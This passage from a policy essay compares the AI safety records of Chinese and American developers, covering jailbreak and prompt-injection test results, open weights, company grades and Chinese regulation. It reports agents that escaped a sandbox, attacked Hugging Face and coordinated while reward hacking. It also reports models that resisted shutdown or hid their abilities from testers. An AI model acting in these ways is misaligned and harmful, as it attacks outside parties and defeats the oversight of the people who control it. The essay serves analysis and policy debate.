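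A profitable argument can still be true, and Chinese laboratories are within a year of the frontier. A better objection to the idea of a race is that the Chinese government may have a different goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that the race frame oversimplifies both countries' goals, and that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a self-reliant chip industry and lower the cost of computing. It also says China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes a Chinese strategy of following the frontier closely while using AI in factories and weapons. A government with those priorities might respond to an American slowdown by putting its extra money into chip plants and robots instead of frontier laboratories.

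## Whether Chinese AI development is less careful than American

China is the country Americans most often expect to gain from an American pause, so the fear that a careless country will take the lead is mostly a fear about China. Safety tests of Chinese models, the conduct of Chinese companies and the demands of the Chinese state are all relevant evidence, but they can support different conclusions. The leading American companies do better than Chinese ones in most safety tests and publish far more about risk. China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, although few of them address catastrophic risks.

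### How the models behave in tests

The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, which compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, an input designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow the planted instructions.

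Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter chip controls, cites the 94 percent figure. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and CAISI isn't neutral either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and a warning against relying on foreign models. CAISI ran the published models on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the tests excluded any filters in DeepSeek's own service. But those filters would have had to block most of the requests to close a gap that large.

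CAISI's next two evaluations of leading Chinese models did not report on safeguards. The November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking measured capability and censorship, and CAISI (2026) measured the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked the model. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack and did not say the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

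CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because anyone who downloads it can run it that way. The comparison shows how well each model is protected against misuse. It measures less exactly how much effort Z.ai put into training GLM-5.2 to behave safely.

DeepSeek seems to have improved less than Z.ai. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, but that low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

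Weak safeguards matter less on a weaker model. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated break-in to a company network once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show which country's safeguards were better.

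Some evaluators in China rank Chinese models higher. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models across 20 areas of safety. Tong and colleagues work mostly at Beijing institutes, but they ranked the Claude models of an American company, Anthropic, as the safest, followed closely by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were less consistent under attack. The ranking covers far more than catastrophic misuse, including privacy and hate speech, on which nearly all the models did well.

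In *DeepSight* (2026), a safety-testing toolkit, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had the best overall score for severe risks, at 74.9 percent, just ahead of two OpenAI models. It also had the worst score for manipulation. Three other Chinese models were at the bottom of the overall ranking, but only about 13 points separated the best and worst of the 14 models. Weighting the risks slightly differently could reorder much of the list.

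Chinese results that agree with CAISI's are more persuasive because national interest cannot explain them. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tested models from 15 developers in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

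### What released weights change

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Users can remove the safeguards, however well designed, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists both problems, along with faults of closed models such as hidden rules and the difficulty of outside auditing.

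Open weights can spread a dangerous ability soon after a closed model first has it. CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. A criminal blocked by Anthropic's filters could download GLM-5.2 instead and remove its refusals.

American companies also release the weights of some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the leading companies keep their best models closed. This difference would matter more if China took the lead and kept publishing weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards from the world's most capable model. At present, Chinese releases are usually less capable than the best American models.

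Z.ai has started to release models more cautiously. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons and offered the model's most sensitive hacking features only to vetted security partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety for such a delay. The delay gave defenders more time, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

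### What developers do and publish

The most detailed comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies using public documents, test results and survey answers. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the six areas.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
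| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies average 1.8 on the index's four-point scale, and the three Chinese companies average 0.7. But Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than xAI overall and higher than Meta on current harms. The top three companies account for most of the American advantage.

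A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published one, and neither has Mistral. The index may underrate companies that take care privately, because graders can judge only what they see, but outsiders cannot check the conduct of a company that publishes nothing. Anthropic says that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

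American companies' safety frameworks are weaker than they look. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to stop development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make stopping depend on what competitors do, so competition already influences how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute quotes reviewers who call these changes a "moving goalpost".

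Outside testing before release appears to be more common among American developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer, including the American and British government institutes, but the longest continuous access any of them had was two to three weeks. Moonshot let the public use Kimi K3 a week before the two institutes published their results, although it had not yet released the weights.

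The time between training and release is harder to compare, because companies seldom say when they finished a model. The longer delays that ChinaTalk attributes to American laboratories partly reflect care. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But a company may also delay a model because it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

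### What the Chinese state requires

China's first binding rules on AI covered the content it produces for the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of public chatbots that could influence opinion and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). More recent measures deal with AI that acts on its own.

| Measure | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
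| Registration of public chatbots (2023) | Binding | Political content, with some rules on privacy and discrimination |
| Labels on AI-generated content (2025) | Binding | Deception |
| Reports of serious cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Binding, but reports go to the authorities | Security, including incidents that AI causes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised in 2025 and 2026) | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |
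| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Ministry policy | Improper behaviour by agents, including "operational loss of control" |
| Standard for the safety of AI agents | Mandatory once finished | Safety of agents |

The chatbot rules require content to uphold "core socialist values". An early draft would have applied the same requirement to all training data, which would have set companies back by months because they relied on foreign material that China censors. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes how officials relaxed the draft. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. The state seems able to get companies to shape a model's behaviour when it checks the result, but it has not yet used that power as firmly against biological or cyber misuse.

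The Chinese state's guidance now puts much more emphasis on catastrophic risks. The first governance framework, in 2024, already said that AI might one day seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2026 version says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of tests into real systems. It requires that AI always remain under human control, but it also calls innovation the "first task". It lists foreign export controls as a risk too, because they can cut off supplies of chips. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why the framework covers both kinds of risk.

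The May 2026 policy goes beyond general principles by telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It also says that users should keep the final decision. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that officials are also drafting the mandatory standard, which the head of Concordia AI says would be the first of its kind. How much safer the standard makes Chinese agents will depend on its tests and enforcement.

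Other recent measures have added less. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new duties for AI developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, and an emergency response guide issued that year did not explicitly address the risks of frontier AI. A state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China #24*).

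The United States has no comparable set of national rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The Future of Life Institute notes that American companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so some of their better conduct may be a response to regulation. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) likewise praises Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling and incident reporting.

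### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of control happened at an American company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, whose chief executive described tens of thousands of automated actions overwhelming its systems. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored.

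OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause. In reward hacking, an AI system raises its score without doing the task as its developers intended. Chinese laboratories have the same problem. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, quotes a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of continued training towards an imperfect objective.

OpenAI came second in the 2026 safety index, which used evidence gathered before the break-in. Its lead and relatively good safety procedures did not prevent it. The incident alone does not prove that OpenAI was less careful than Chinese laboratories, because a weaker model in an equally flawed sandbox might not have escaped. Researchers said that in August Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese models can also evade controls.

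Chinese laboratories have disclosed milder incidents. Colville found technical papers describing agents that misused network access they already had or crashed internal systems, but none describing an attack by an agent on another organisation. There may have been no such attack, or companies may not have reported one publicly. Neither country's national rules guarantee public disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic still disclosed several incidents, and California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in.

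A Chinese company might have less freedom to speak than an American one. Z.ai removed a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expects that China would withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with Covid-19 (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Such secrecy can make an accident worse, as it did when the Soviet Union concealed the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

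The break-in also put pressure on American companies to loosen their safeguards. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's restrictions hindered the work, so its team used GLM-5.2 instead. According to the state news agency ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), Trump's former adviser David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. The agency had an obvious interest in the story. But a safeguard that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers is a poor measure of care, and people can cite one country's lax safeguards to argue for loosening another's.

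### Which causes would disappear if China led

Chinese companies may take less care partly because they are behind. That would fit the race models, in which a follower gives up safety to catch up, and the three companies at the top of the safety index are also among the leaders in capability. Mistral, which is behind them and is subject to Europe's AI Act, scored lowest. Tong and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version, which supports the assumption that safety can reduce performance. But nine companies are too few to establish that being behind makes a company less careful, and Anthropic might be careful even if it were behind.

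If China took the lead, its companies would no longer have to catch up with the United States, but Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would still compete with one another, just as the leading American companies do. The government, however, might become stricter if the lead made it more confident. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing's balance between growth and control has shifted with its view of China's technological and economic strength. In 2023 companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, which shows that Beijing can hold products back. But those rules were largely about content, and stricter content rules would not make an AI system less likely to escape.

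Scarce compute is another possible cause. In conversations reported in a Lawfare article, researchers at Chinese companies almost all complained of it. Safety tests and filters take chips that a company could otherwise use for training or serving customers, and Z.ai, with revenue of only $105 million in 2025, has few to spare. Subsidies could relieve the shortage, but they would not necessarily make companies more careful, because a government trying to overtake other countries would want the extra chips used to make its models more capable. xAI has far more compute than Z.ai and still received a lower safety grade. A subsidy would be more likely to increase care if the government reserved part of it for safety work and made the rest depend on passing outside tests.

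Neither a lead in AI nor more money would automatically change the state's priorities. Beijing wants AI throughout its economy, and companies have mostly followed its guidance on risk instead of developing their own. The safety index criticises this as "complete passivity". A Chinese lead could, however, weaken one argument for waiting. The think tank that gave loss of control a modest priority did so because the danger seemed distant, and it would seem less distant if Chinese laboratories were building the most advanced systems.

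The commercial reasons for publishing weights might weaken too. Free models can help a company that is behind win users, and Trivium says about 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face now start from Chinese ones. A company with the best model has more to gain by charging for access, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models private. But openness has also become part of China's foreign policy. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged a conference audience in July 2026 to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". When China introduced new export controls on AI that autumn, Concordia AI judged that they would not end the release of open weights. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's position.
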